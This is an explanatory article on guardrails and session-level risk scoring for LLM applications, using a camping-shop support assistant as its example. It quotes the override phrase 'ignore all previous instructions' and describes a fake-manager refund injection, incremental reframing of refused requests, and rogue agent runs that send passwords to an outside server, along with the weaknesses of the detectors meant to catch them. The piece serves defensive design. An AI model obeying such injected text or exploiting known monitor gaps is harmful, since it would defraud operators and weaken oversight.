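# Session telemetry and hard guardrails in deployed LLM applications: when to block, warn or log

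## What an application can check, and what it can do about the result

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. An LLM application is a product built around one, such as a support chatbot or a search tool for company documents. Ordinary software in the application collects the user's message, sends it to the model and handles the output. Nobody can fully predict a model's replies, so developers add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can change what happens to a request, a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a request from the model for other software to act, such as to look up an order or pay a refund.

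Some guardrails are hard rules, which always refuse a message that meets an exact condition, such as being over 20,000 characters long. Other checks produce soft signals, which are scores or flags that give evidence of risk but don't prove a violation. Session telemetry is the record of soft signals that an application computes over a whole conversation. Developers disagree about what each kind of check should trigger, especially whether a score should ever be enough to cut a user off.

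### One message through a support assistant

Suppose an online camping gear shop runs a support assistant. A customer writes that her tent came with a bent pole and asks for $10 off. Her message and the assistant's reply make one turn. A session is the sequence of turns in the conversation, which the application stores under one identifier.

Before calling the model, the application checks the message's size and counts recent requests from the same address. Neither check requires interpreting the message. In *Conversational Risk Accumulation*, a guide for developers, Mishra (2026) puts such rules first because they take little computation and a request that fails them uses no model time. The application returns the standard web error code 413 for an oversized message and 429 for too many requests.

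The input check comes next. It can match text against patterns, such as the shape of a card number or phrases typical of prompt injection (text meant to override the developer's instructions). It can also use another model to classify the message. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, a documentation page for the company's guardrail library, has a sample configuration for this kind of shop. The developer describes the permitted subjects, such as order status and returns. A model then classifies the message as inside or outside them and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. The check fires only if the confidence reaches the threshold, the minimum score at which a system acts, which is 0.7 in this sample.

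The tent message passes and goes to the model. The check and the model call can also overlap. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for the same library distinguishes a "preflight" stage, which finishes before the model call, from an "input" stage, which runs alongside it. The overlap reduces waiting time, but the shop may pay for a model call whose answer it discards.

The model proposes a tool call to issue a $10 credit on this order. The application checks the tool's name against an allowlist and the call's details against the shop's limits: the order must belong to the logged-in customer, and no single credit may exceed $20. The payment software runs only after these checks pass. The application also needs to check what a tool returns, since a web page or file can contain injected instructions as easily as a user's message can. Finally, the application checks the model's reply for problems such as other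 people's e-mail addresses. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers the same four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* also lists checks on the documents that an application retrieves for the model and on the flow of the dialogue.

After the reply, the application updates the session record. Mishra advises developers to store identifiers, scores and hashes (short codes computed from texts to stand in for them) there and to keep the full transcript out of the logs. There are three kinds of scores. A drift score measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic or stated purpose. A sensitive-content flag marks a reply that contains, or seems to contain, protected information. A refusal-shift measure tracks whether the model refuses less often as the session goes on.

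How useful these checks are depends partly on implementation details. In OpenAI's library, a check that crashes lets the message through unless the developer has turned on a strict mode. OpenAI also tells developers to add a message to the conversation history only after it has passed, so that blocked text does not go back to the model on every later turn. That is sensible, but a session score computed from the history alone will then miss every blocked attempt. Those attempts are some of the best evidence that a session is going wrong, so the application has to log them separately. The drift score also needs the right starting point. Mishra warns that a new browser tab can look like a new chat while an old first message is still in storage, and the score then compares the new question with the old topic.

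### Counting the errors

Imagine that the shop's staff read 1,000 finished sessions and find 50 that broke policy. They then look up which of the 1,000 a session check had flagged at its current threshold. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless sessions | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| All sessions | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 sessions, 50 are harmful, so the base rate is 5%. The check flags 40 of those 50, a detection rate (also called recall) of 80%. It also flags 38 of the 950 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of 4%. Of the 78 sessions it flags, 40 are harmful, so its precision is about 51%.

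Harmless sessions so heavily outnumber harmful ones that even with a false-positive rate of 4%, nearly half the alarms are wrong. Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because the check classifies 95.2% of the sessions correctly and a check that never flagged anything would manage 95%. Google advises developers in its machine-learning course to avoid accuracy as a measure when one class is rare.

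Raising the threshold tends to produce fewer false alarms and more misses. To judge a score apart from any particular threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Google's *Classification* lesson explains AUROC as the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC is good reason to think that a score carries information, but it doesn't show how many customers a block would affect, which depends on the threshold and the mix of traffic.

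Each of these rates also needs a unit, such as users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's initial estimate that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference in the base rate for the same product and condition.

### Certainty of the test, severity of the response

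The words "hard" and "soft" combine how certain a test is with how much the system does when the test fires. Mishra's usage is typical. He describes hard guardrails mainly by their test (they are rules) and soft ones by their response (they warn, log or show a banner). Some existing guardrails fit neither term, such as an exact rule that only logs or a vague score that removes users.

| | Mild response | Severe response |
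|---|---|---|
| Exact test | A rate limit only counts the requests above the limit | A tool call outside the allowlist never runs |
| Uncertain test | A high drift score puts a note on a staff dashboard | A high drift score ends the chat |

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers the top row as a set of options. Its *Rate-based rule request rate limiting behavior* describes a single limit on requests to which the customer can attach different actions. "Block" stops the excess requests. "Count" records them without limiting them. "CAPTCHA" sends the client a puzzle, and a client that solves it gets a token and may continue above the limit.

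Microsoft separates the two questions in the same way for uncertain tests. Each control in Foundry specifies a risk, the checkpoints at which to scan for it, and an action, either "annotate" or "annotate and block". For agents (applications in which the model carries out tasks through tools), however, the platform's preview version supports only "annotate and block".

Keyword blocks are hard to place in the table. An application can tell exactly whether a message contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", but their presence is uncertain evidence that the sender is attacking the assistant. The tent's maker may have put a correction slip in the box that tells buyers to ignore all previous instructions and follow the new sheet, and a puzzled customer may copy it into the chat. A capable attacker, meanwhile, will reword the phrase. Sobolik and George acknowledge in *LLM guardrails*,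 a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, that sophisticated attackers can often get round static filters. A developer who groups a keyword block with the size limit because both are "rules" will trust it too much.

The responses themselves form a ladder, roughly from mild to severe:

- Log: record the verdict and let the message through.
- Warn: show a notice to the user or to staff.
- Add friction: demand a CAPTCHA or a new login, or suggest a break.
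- Change the model: route the chat to a more cautious one.
- Refuse one request: withhold a reply or a tool call and leave the chat open.
- End the session: close the chat.

Large providers already use most of these measures. OpenAI reports that it routes some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks in long sessions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or trained to detect particular violations. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, a milder step than changing the model. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply entirely. Warnings to the account holder and, in severe cases, account termination apply beyond a single session.

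The order is only rough, because a forced login is a small nuisance for a user who has her phone but locks her out if she doesn't. The effect on the user also depends on whether she can undo the action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole run of an agent that works for long periods. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and resumes it if the alarm was false. Pausing is a session action, meaning an intervention on the whole session, as are forcing a login, changing the model and closing the chat. It disrupts the user far less than closing the chat does.

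### How a session can break policy when no message does

In the tent example, the shop's policy allows $20 of goodwill credit per conversation, but its tool check limits each credit to $20. The customer gets $10 for the bent pole, then another $10 each for a missing bag of pegs, a stiff zip, a late delivery and a torn box as she mentions them. Each request passes its checks because it is polite, on topic and below the limit, so the session ends with $50 of credit instead of the $20 the policy allows.

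Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a preprint, define this pattern formally and call it conversational risk accumulation. Let a session S consist of turns t₁ to tₙ, let g(tᵢ) be a risk score that uses turn i alone, and let G(tᵢ) be a score that also uses the turns before it. The pattern occurs when three things hold:

1. The session as a whole violates the policy.
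2. The largest g(tᵢ) stays below the turn threshold τ.
3. For some choice of G, the largest G(tᵢ) reaches the session threshold θ.

In the shop example, g is the credit granted in one turn and G is the running total, both measured in dollars rather than the preprint's turn scores of 0 to 1. Both thresholds are just above $20. g never exceeds $10, so it stays below its threshold, but G exceeds its threshold on the third request.

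The third condition requires only that some suitable G exist, so somebody still has to find it. This is trivial for goodwill credit, because the developer can add up the amounts and write a hard rule on the total without using a score, so a check on the whole session can be as exact as a check on one message.

An application can only estimate other kinds of accumulation, because they have no such sum. Mishra and colleagues describe users who split a prohibited procedure into innocent-looking questions, users who collect harmless facts about a person until the facts identify them, and users who reframe a refused request until the model complies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds the case of an ordinary request that means something else after earlier signs of distress. The model's own caution may also be least dependable in long chats,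 which OpenAI has listed among the places where its safeguards can fall short.

The session may also be too small a unit. Our camper could open a new chat tomorrow and start again from zero, unless the shop keeps a total per account. For rare, serious risks, OpenAI carries short factual notes from one conversation to the next and keeps them for a limited time. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries to find behaviour that breaks its rules only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations.

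### Three views and four questions

Developers who accept all this still disagree about which cells of the two-by-two table to use. Some would refuse automatically only under fixed rules, because a developer can state in advance exactly what those rules will refuse. Others would add session scores, but use them only to log or warn until people have reviewed the results. Mishra recommends this alongside the fixed rules, and puts session actions last in his order of rollout. Still others think a classifier's verdict should block in real time despite its uncertainty, because a log entry does nothing about a harmful reply that the user has already read.

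Four questions divide them, and evidence bears on each:

- Do session scores find anything useful that checks on single messages miss? If they do not, it hardly matters what the scores may trigger.
- What does a false positive cost when the system logs, when it warns and when it blocks? The case for blocking on a classifier's verdict depends on keeping that cost low.
- Do logs and warnings prevent harm, or do they mostly document it?
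- Can a staged rollout, starting with a check that runs on live traffic without acting, show that an automatic session action is safe?

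## The case for fixed rules that always refuse

Some developers would let an application refuse automatically only when an exact condition holds. They expect the model to fail sometimes, because a customer tricks it or because it misreads an ordinary request, so they put the refusal in plain code outside the model. A rule such as "more than 20,000 characters" or "more than $50" then gives the same result every time, however persuasive the message. Brown (2026), in ClickHouse's *LLM guardrails*, says that an attacker cannot persuade a guardrail because it takes no part in the conversation. This is true of exact rules, but an attacker can try to mislead a guardrail that is itself a language model, because it reads the attacker's text.

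Current security guidance also leans toward fixed rules. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of the main security risks to LLM applications. When OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, said security must assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and called for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". Prompt injection is still first on the list, and no reliable way to prevent it exists, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security firm Citadelo (2026). The new edition keeps input filtering but gives it a lower priority than limits on what the model may do and where its output may go.

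Another security firm, Mend.io, points out in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that most of these limits are old. For twenty years, security teams have used spending limits, human approval of irreversible actions and least privilege (giving a program only the access its job requires). Mend.io also argues that a component cannot limit its own damage, because whatever fools the model into making a payment could also fool it about the payment limit.

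OWASP's ranking of LLM risks doesn't measure how well fixed rules work. A community vote makes up 75% of the ranking and incident data the other 25%, and the incidents show where applications fail, not what would have stopped them from failing. If the ranking used incident counts alone, prompt injection would drop out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the counts could also be low because prompt injection is a smaller threat than the ranking suggests.

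Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, studied three business applications and concluded that models should propose actions and deterministic code (code that gives the same output for the same input) should decide which ones go ahead. But they counted a framework as suitable only if it followed that division, so the conclusion partly follows from the method. The better argument for fixed rules rests on what each rule does, and a developer can work out most of that without running the application.

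### Limits on size and rate

A size limit works in stages. The web server checks a request's declared length and immediately refuses the request if that length is too high. Since a client can declare a false length, the server also counts the bytes as they arrive and stops reading at the limit. The application may then count tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. Counting characters gives only a rough estimate, because the same number of characters takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

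The limit also has to cover the whole input, because chat applications usually resend the earlier turns with each new message. Twenty messages of 20,000 characters each would pass a per-message limit, but the last call would carry 400,000 characters plus the replies.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes the attacks that such limits address. An attacker can flood an application with large inputs until it slows down or stops, or run up the bill of an operator who pays per use, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". A moderation check could pass every message in either attack, because the harm comes from the volume rather than the content. OWASP recommends size checks, limits on the number of requests from one source, and timeouts for expensive operations.

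Many rate limiters use the token-bucket algorithm. Its tokens are permits to send a request and have nothing to do with text tokens, so they are called permits here. The application keeps a bucket for each sender, with a fixed capacity and a fixed refill rate, and does the following when a request arrives:

1. It looks up how many permits the bucket held at the last update and how long ago that was.
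2. It adds the permits earned since then, up to the bucket's capacity.
3. If the bucket holds at least one permit, it removes one and lets the request through. Otherwise it refuses the request with error code 429.

The bucket's capacity allows short bursts, and the refill rate sets the long-run limit. If a bucket holds B permits and gains r permits a minute, the application can accept at most B + rT requests in T minutes. With 20 permits and a refill of 20 a minute, the maximum is 1,220 requests in an hour. If limits on input and reply length keep every request below two cents, one sender can cost the operator at most $24.40 in that hour. The developer can calculate this before launch, without knowing who will send the messages or why.

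Suppose a company has 200 staff who all reach the assistant through one internet address, and each of them sends a message every five minutes. Nobody is sending much, but together they send 40 requests a minute to a bucket that gains only 20 permits a minute. A full bucket runs out in about a minute, and the application then refuses about half of the messages. People who get an error tend to press Send again. If each of them retries once, about 68 requests a minute arrive and the application refuses about 70% of them, so still only 20 a minute get through.

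The software worked as written, but the developer wanted to limit each person and limited each address instead. A separate bucket for each logged-in account would fix this, since an employee would use one permit every five minutes. It makes sense to keep an address limit as well, set much higher, because visitors who haven't logged in have no account and an attacker can open many. If several servers handle the traffic, they also need to share the count, since four servers with separate buckets would allow four times the intended rate.

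Limiting the number of requests does not control cost well when one request can trigger many model calls, as with agents. Citadelo therefore recommends limits based on text tokens, hard spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it loops or keeps launching subtasks. A token bucket can enforce the text-token limit if the application deducts the most text tokens a call could use before making it, then returns the unused ones afterward.

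### Checks on what the model proposes

Schema checks and allowlists on model output run after the model call, so they save no model time, but they can stop the application from acting on a bad output.

A schema formally describes the shape that data must have. The schema for a refund tool might require exactly two fields: an eight-digit order number and an amount above zero with at most two decimal places. The application parses the model's proposed call, looks for missing or extra fields, and checks each value's type and range. An amount of "whatever seems fair" fails because it is not a number, and a call with an extra field that reads "approved by manager" fails too. But a schema check does not verify whose order it is, so a correctly formed call can still refund a stranger.

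An allowlist names the acceptable values, and the application refuses everything else. If the model's job is to sort messages into "delivery", "returns" and "billing", the application accepts only those three words. It can also accept links only to the shop's own website. Checks like these matter most when a model's output goes straight into other software. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* lists consequences of skipping them, including cross-site scripting, in which a script hidden in the output runs in a reader's browser, and command injection, in which the output runs as a command on a server.

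The alternative to an allowlist is a blocklist, which lists the forbidden values. It lets through any attack its author didn't foresee, whereas gaps in an allowlist cause it to refuse legitimate values. For payments and server commands, refusing a legitimate value is usually less harmful than letting an attack through. An allowlist doesn't work for ordinary prose, because nobody can list every acceptable answer to a question about tents, for example.

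Take a refund tool that accepts only the customer's own orders, up to $50 each. The model proposes a refund of $45, and the application then takes these steps:

1. It takes the customer's identity from her login, never from the conversation or the model's call.
2. It looks up the order and checks that it belongs to her.
3. It adds any earlier refunds on the order to the $45 and checks that the total exceeds neither $50 nor the price she paid.
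4. It records the refund under a unique reference and pays, so that a repeated call with the same reference cannot trigger a second payment.

The application pays nothing if any step fails or cannot run because the order database is down. In the third step, two calls that arrive together could both find no earlier refunds and both go through, so the application has to lock the order's record until it has finished with the first call.

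Suppose a customer writes that she is a regional manager testing the system and that the assistant must refund $900 on somebody else's order. Her message may lead the model to attempt the refund, but the application only checks whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer and whether the amount is within the limit. The most she can get is a $50 refund on each order she placed.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to put authorisation in the systems that carry out an action, rather than rely on the model to decide what it may do. It also asks for "complete mediation", meaning that every request to those systems passes through the check. Otherwise, if the same assistant also had a tool that ran arbitrary database commands, an attacker could use it to change who owned an order and then ask for the refund.

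That is why Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends giving a model few tools with narrow functions. For example, Citadelo describes an assistant that summarises e-mail, which needs to read the user's mail with that user's permissions but doesn't need to send any. OWASP also recommends human approval for some actions. An application that writes social media posts should get the user's approval inside the tool that publishes them. The camping shop could similarly have a member of staff approve refunds above $50.

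Exact rules are also easy to test and explain. A developer can confirm that the tool pays $50.00 and refuses $50.01, and can repeat the test whenever the shop changes models. A customer whose request fails can learn which limit she hit and what to do about it. Rules also add little delay. Brown gives typical delays of under a millisecond for a rule and hundreds of milliseconds for a model acting as a judge, but shows no measurements.

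### Over-broad rules and mistaken patterns

A fixed rule that is too broad refuses harmless requests, as with the 200 employees. A customer who pastes a 30,000-character insurance report and asks which parts of it cover her tent will hit the size limit. If the shop starts to sell kayaks and nobody adds them to the list of product categories, the application will reject correct answers about kayaks. In each case, the check works as written but tests for the wrong thing. Staff can usually reproduce the problem from a single complaint, then raise the limit or add the missing entry.

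Pattern blocks can also mistake harmless text for harmful text. Mishra lists two of them among his hard guardrails, a keyword block on attack phrases and a block on messages that look as if they contain a secret, such as a US Social Security number. The second is useful because a secret that never leaves the application cannot end up in the model provider's records. But a Social Security number is nine digits, which people usually write in groups of three, two and four, so a block that looks for that pattern would also stop a message about a tent pole with the part number 482-31-9075.

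Some patterns allow a better test. The last digit of a payment card number is a checksum calculated from the other digits, so checking it removes about nine in ten accidental matches. Social Security numbers have no checksum. For personal data in replies, Brown suggests masking the matched text where possible instead of blocking the whole reply. Masking is a milder response to an uncertain match, but it wouldn't help the customer with the tent pole much, since the shop needs the part number.

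Attack phrases are harder still to catch, because attackers can rewrite them. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that undoes common disguises before looking for known phrases. It standardises unusual characters, collapses spaces and decodes encoded passages. The matching took a median of 2.1 milliseconds, against 18.4 for the small trained classifier that ran after it. With no other defence, the two together cut the share of successful attacks from 71.4% to 44.2% and wrongly stopped 5.1% of harmless queries. The paper doesn't break down either figure between them. With two further layers of defence, 32 test attacks still succeeded. Twelve of those used new phrasings, and five were spread over several turns.

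### A test of patterns on their own

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured a pattern detector separately in *StepShield*. Each test item was a whole run of an agent that writes and runs code, not a chat message. In a "rogue" run, the agent departs from its authorised task in a harmful way, for example by sending passwords to an outside server. The researchers had models generate 108 rogue runs and 108 harmless ones with matching tasks, all from incident templates that had not been used to develop the detectors. Each detector received one step at a time, before the agent carried it out.

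The pattern detector used 847 regular expressions (text-matching patterns) drawn from established security rule sets. It flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs but also 77.8% of the harmless ones. A model-based judge, GPT-4.1-mini with a safety prompt, flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the harmless ones.

Half of the runs in this test were rogue, which no operator would expect in practice, so the researchers projected the results to a base rate of 8.1%. Out of 1,000 runs, 81 would then be rogue and 919 harmless:

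| Detector | Rogue runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 patterns | 70 | 715 | 0.089 |
| Model-based judge | 77 | 51 | about 0.60 |

A run has an 8.1% chance of being rogue before any check and an 8.9% chance after the pattern detector flags it. The flag adds almost no information because the detector fires on most rogue runs and most non-rogue runs. Its correct flags were also mostly accidental. On average it fired five steps before the agent did anything wrong, and among the rogue runs it flagged, its timing was no better than picking a step at random.

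Felicia and colleagues ran the patterns first, since they take little compute, and used the judge only when the patterns gave no confident verdict. This combination flagged 75.9% of rogue runs and 44.4% of harmless ones, worse than the judge alone on both counts. The patterns' confident verdicts were often wrong, and the judge did not review them.

Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight. Testing one set of 847 patterns doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Code contains many file deletions, network calls and permission changes that may be suspicious or routine depending on the task, but these are rare in a camping shop's chatbot. The runs were also synthetic, and the 8.1% comes from how the researchers built their larger test set. If only 1% of runs were rogue, even the judge's precision would fall to about 0.15. Still,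 the result is strong evidence against assuming that a long list of security patterns makes a good automatic block.

The results from a third detector are a bigger problem for defenders of fixed rules. It checked 23 categories of constraint, such as a ban on network calls to domains outside an approved list. These constraints look much more like the allowlists that security engineers recommend, but the detector flagged only 24.1% of rogue runs and 25% of harmless ones, which is no better than chance. It missed every case in which an agent gained extra permissions or hijacked computing power.

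The study measured how well a constraint violation identifies a rogue run, but an allowlist can be useful without identifying one. If it refuses a call to an unapproved domain, no data goes there, whether or not the run is rogue. This is only a partial defense of fixed rules, because refusals in a quarter of harmless runs would make an agent very annoying to use and suggest that general constraints fit particular tasks badly. The refund limit works better because a developer wrote it for one tool and knows what that tool is for.

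The best version of this view therefore excludes some of the usual rules. Limits on size, rate, tools and amounts can trigger automatic refusals, because crossing the limit is itself what the developer wants to prevent. A keyword or secret pattern, like a learned classifier, needs evidence of its accuracy on the application's own traffic before it is used to refuse requests automatically.

### Harm that stays within the limits

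Suppose our camper asks whether she can keep warm by running a gas stove inside her tent, and the assistant tells her it's fine if she leaves the flap open. The question is short and on topic, and the assistant calls no tool and reveals no secret. The exchange passes every fixed rule, but the carbon monoxide could kill her. A developer could write a rule about stoves, but would have to anticipate the danger first.

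Failures like this can happen without an attacker. OWASP's voters ranked misinformation near the bottom of the 2026 list, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. Mend.io takes this to mean that security staff watch for attackers, while the most expensive failures happen when a model is wrong and a system acts on its answer.

Rules about identity have a similar gap. The refund tool checks which account is logged in, but it can't verify who is typing. If a man knows his former partner's password, he can ask the assistant where her latest order is going, and a rule that checks the account will allow it because the order belongs to that account. Fixed rules also miss things that build up gradually when there is no running total to check.

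The defenders reply that they aim to limit the damage when detection fails, and never claimed to detect all this. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes the task as containing what a fooled agent can reach before it acts. If the shop caps all automatic refunds at $2,000 a day, an attacker who completely controls the assistant can take no more than that in refunds each day until somebody notices. Unlike any detector, the cap works equally well against tricks that nobody has invented yet.

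This reply is strong wherever the harm has to pass through a payment, a tool or a computing bill, because code can cap each of those. It is much weaker for an assistant that mainly gives advice, because the only comparable cap is on the number of answers, and a single bad answer about the stove is enough to cause harm.

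## The case for scoring the session and only logging or warning

Harm that stays within every fixed limit can still leave traces across a conversation. An application can score those traces and show the result to people without using it to restrict anyone. Mishra argues for starting this way. He calls session scores hints for dashboards, alerts and gentle notices, and "not a courtroom verdict". His rule of thumb is that a score shouldn't block users automatically if a developer can't explain it to a product manager in one short sentence.

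One of his reasons is that heuristics misfire. For example, a user who asks for fake e-mail addresses to fill a demo triggers the sensitive-content flag although nothing has leaked. His other reason is that people rarely have labelled examples of bad sessions. Mishra and colleagues add that production logs usually contain many harmless sessions and few harmful ones, which are often unlabelled.

A threshold is hard to trust when it is based on only a few labelled sessions. Suppose the camping shop's staff have confirmed 20 bad sessions and a score flags 16 of them. The detection rate is 80%, but with so few sessions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which is weak evidence for closing anybody's chat.

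Ranking sessions for review requires much less accuracy than blocking them. In the invented counts from the start, a check flagged 78 of 1,000 sessions, and 40 of those 78 were harmful. Staff who read 78 sessions picked at random should expect to find about four harmful ones, while staff who read the 78 flagged sessions would find 40. If the check ended every session it flagged, it would wrongly end 38, so a precision of 51% can be poor for blocking and very good for choosing which sessions to read. Staff should still read some unflagged sessions to find harmful ones the check missed.

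An application that only logs the score also doesn't keep the user waiting, because it can send the reply first and compute the score afterwards. Mishra and colleagues timed their three signals on an ordinary processor at 73 milliseconds a turn for an eight-turn chat and 1.7 seconds a turn for a 128-turn chat. The time grows because their software recomputes the signals over the whole conversation at each turn.

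The advocates mainly want to limit what a score can trigger before people have checked it, and they don't rule out stronger measures later. Mishra allows session actions once a team has tuned its thresholds on real traffic. For sessions above the threshold, the preprint recommends first asking the user what she is trying to do, then escalating as far as ending the session if the risk persists. But its default thresholds trigger only warnings, and Mishra and colleagues describe the score as an input to a wider review process.

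### Drift from the opening intent

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which works like an arrow with a direction. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Let e₀ be the embedding of the user's opening intent and eₜ the embedding of a summary of the conversation at turn t. The raw drift score is

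S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

and lies between 0 and 2. If our camper opens with a bent tent pole and the summary some turns later has a cosine of 0.4 with that opening, the raw drift is 0.6.

The formula doesn't measure harm, so a customer who asks about tent poles, then delivery times, then a present for her nephew will get a high drift score. In an April version of the preprint, Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that drift gives false alarms when people legitimately change topics, and they rely on the combined score to reduce the effect.

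The score depends heavily on the anchor, the text the application compares everything with. Many chats open with "Hi, is anyone there?", which is a poor anchor because nearly everything a customer says later is far from it. Mishra and colleagues suggest instead using the average embedding of recently retrieved passages for an assistant that answers from company documents, and the learning objective for a tutoring program. The shop could similarly use a description of what its assistant is for, and a customer who switches from tents to stoves would then probably count as on topic.

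### Sensitive facts that add up

The sensitive-content signal in Mishra's article is simple: it goes up when a reply contains patterns such as an e-mail address or the words "API key". The preprint has a more elaborate version, which adds up what the model has revealed about each person or organisation:

1. Software finds names and identifiers, such as phone numbers, in each reply.
2. For each kind of entity, the developer has listed the attributes that matter. For a person, these might be name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details.
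3. Each attribute belongs to a tier: public, internal, confidential or restricted. The tiers have weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35.
4. For each entity k, the software adds the weights of the revealed attributes to get wₖ. It then multiplies wₖ by the square of aₖ, the share of the listed attributes that the model has revealed.
5. It adds up the results for all entities and divides by the largest total weight they could have.

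As a formula,

S₂(t) = Σ wₖaₖ² / Σ wₖᵐᵃˣ

The square reflects the idea that a nearly complete profile is much more dangerous than a few scattered facts. Suppose somebody asks the shop's assistant about the woman who repairs its tents. In this example, her name is public, her employer and role are internal, her town and phone number are confidential, and her working hours are restricted. These tiers are invented. The weights of the six facts add up to 1.

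| Fact revealed | Total weight | Share of attributes | S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.05 | 1/6 | 0.001 |
| Employer | 0.15 | 2/6 | 0.02 |
| Phone number | 0.35 | 3/6 | 0.09 |
| Town | 0.55 | 4/6 | 0.24 |
| Working hours | 0.90 | 5/6 | 0.63 |
| Role | 1.00 | 6/6 | 1.00 |

Mishra and colleagues set a warning threshold of 0.20 for this signal, so staff would get a notice at the fourth fact. A check that looks at each reply separately might pass all six.

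The score doesn't depend on who is asking. If a customer confirms her own name, address, phone number and hours at home for a delivery, the same weights give 0.36. The application therefore has to exclude a logged-in customer's own details. The April version of the preprint mentions medical consultations as a similar case, since they require collecting facts about the patient.

The denominator is a bigger problem, because it covers every entity in the conversation. Suppose the assistant has revealed four facts about the repairer, for a score of 0.24, and then names four other employees. The maximum weight rises from 1 to 5 and the score falls to 0.05, although the assistant has revealed more. Mishra and colleagues list attackers who spread disclosures across many entities as an open problem, but with this formula a customer who asks about several people could hide a disclosure by accident.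 Recording the highest score for any one person would avoid this problem.

### Refusals that become rarer

For the refusal-shift measure, the application labels each reply 1 if it contains a refusal or hedge and 0 if it doesn't. It then fits a straight line to the most recent labels and reverses the sign of the slope:

S₃(t) = −slope(rₜ₋₆, …, rₜ)

The default window goes back six turns, so it contains seven labels. The value is positive when refusals are becoming rarer.

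In their preprint, Mishra and colleagues code a compliant reply as 1 and a refusal as 0, but they also call the label a refusal indicator and want a positive S₃ to mean fewer refusals. With their coding, S₃ would rise as the model became stricter. Coding a refusal as 1 gives the meaning they intend.

If the labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the turns are numbered from −3 to 3 so that their average is zero, the slope is the sum of each turn number times its label, divided by the sum of the squared turn numbers. That is (−3 − 2 − 1)/28, or −6/28, so S₃ is about 0.21.

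These labels could come from a user who kept pressing until the model complied, or from a customer who asked three times for a staff discount and then went back to asking about her tent pole. The customer may also have logged in after the third turn, which allowed the assistant to discuss her order. The April version lists such changes in a user's privileges as a source of false alarms. The measure can't separate these cases because the labels describe only the replies, not whether each request deserved a refusal.

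The signal also fades. After seven replies without a refusal, every label in the window is 0 and S₃ returns to 0. A user who got the model to stop refusing and kept going would then have the same S₃ as a user the model never refused. Mishra and colleagues suggest that applications require a sustained period of low risk before clearing a warning, which would help.

Their software recognises refusals by looking for typical phrases. They compared its output on 200 excerpts with that of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and the two agreed on 11.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.00, and they had wanted at least 0.7 before treating the two as interchangeable. The comparison is odd because Llama Guard classified whether the text was unsafe, not whether a reply contained a refusal. The result is a reason not to treat the phrase-based signal as a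 measure of harm, but it doesn't show how many refusals the phrases miss.

### One number for the session

The three signals have different ranges, so Mishra and colleagues rescale two of them before adding them up. They divide drift by 2. They put the refusal shift through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The combined score is

CRA(t) = 0.35 × S₁/2 + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κS₃)

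where CRA stands for conversational risk accumulation and κ is a saturation constant that controls how quickly the last term approaches its maximum. The preprint has no default value for κ. The example below uses 5, which is an arbitrary choice.

Suppose a session has a raw drift of 0.6, a disclosure score of 0.25 (about the level after the fourth fact in the table above) and the seven refusal labels from the last example.

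| Signal | Raw value | Rescaled value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.105 |
| Disclosure | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.113 |
| Refusal shift | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.149 |
| Combined | | | | 0.37 |

The default warning threshold for the combined score is 0.45, so this session gets no overall warning. But it is above the separate disclosure threshold of 0.20, so staff would still see a notice about sensitive content.

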